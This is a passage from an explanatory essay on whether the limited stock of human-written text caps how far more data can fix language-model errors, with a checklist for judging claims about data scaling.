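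An error that unlimited data would fix may still be permanent if the data run out. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the world's usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times, so the number of different tokens is smaller. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

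Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Training on the whole stock, at its central estimate, would use about eight times as many tokens. This would divide the data term in Shu and colleagues' bound by about 2.9 and the one in the refitted Chinchilla curve by about 2.2, but neither term would disappear.

Even the whole stock of text may hold too few examples of rare cases. Zhao describes a simple theory in which a model learns separate skills in order of how often they appear in the training text. Suppose learning to repair an unusual machine takes 1,000 examples, and one appears in every trillion tokens. A model would eventually learn the skill from unlimited text, but 300 trillion tokens contain only about 300 examples.

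This limit applies to text that developers collect as they find it. Someone could write 1,000 examples about the machine, which would change the training distribution, or put its manual in a search index, which would change the interface. Images, video and private documents would also add to the stock of data. In areas such as formal mathematics and board games, programs can generate and check as many examples as anyone wants. Generated text helps less with facts that nobody has recorded, because a model can't recover them from its existing data, however much it writes.

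### When the verdict is informative

A claim about what more data would do for a modern language model is informative under the following conditions:

- The analyst states how model size and training time grow with the data. For the bin learner, the limit is 0, 0.2 or something in between, depending on the route.
- The claim specifies the numerical precision and how many intermediate steps the model may write. A shallow transformer can follow the ball through a list of swaps of any length if it writes down each position, but probably not if it must answer at once.
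- The harness stays fixed, or is the only thing that changes. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% can reveal an effect of the harness because the model and the games were the same.
- Someone has tested the harness on tasks its designers hadn't seen. The harness that took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game gave it no help on another.
- The data needed to come close to the limit exist, or someone could produce them. The repair skill needs about three times as many examples as the whole stock of text would provide.
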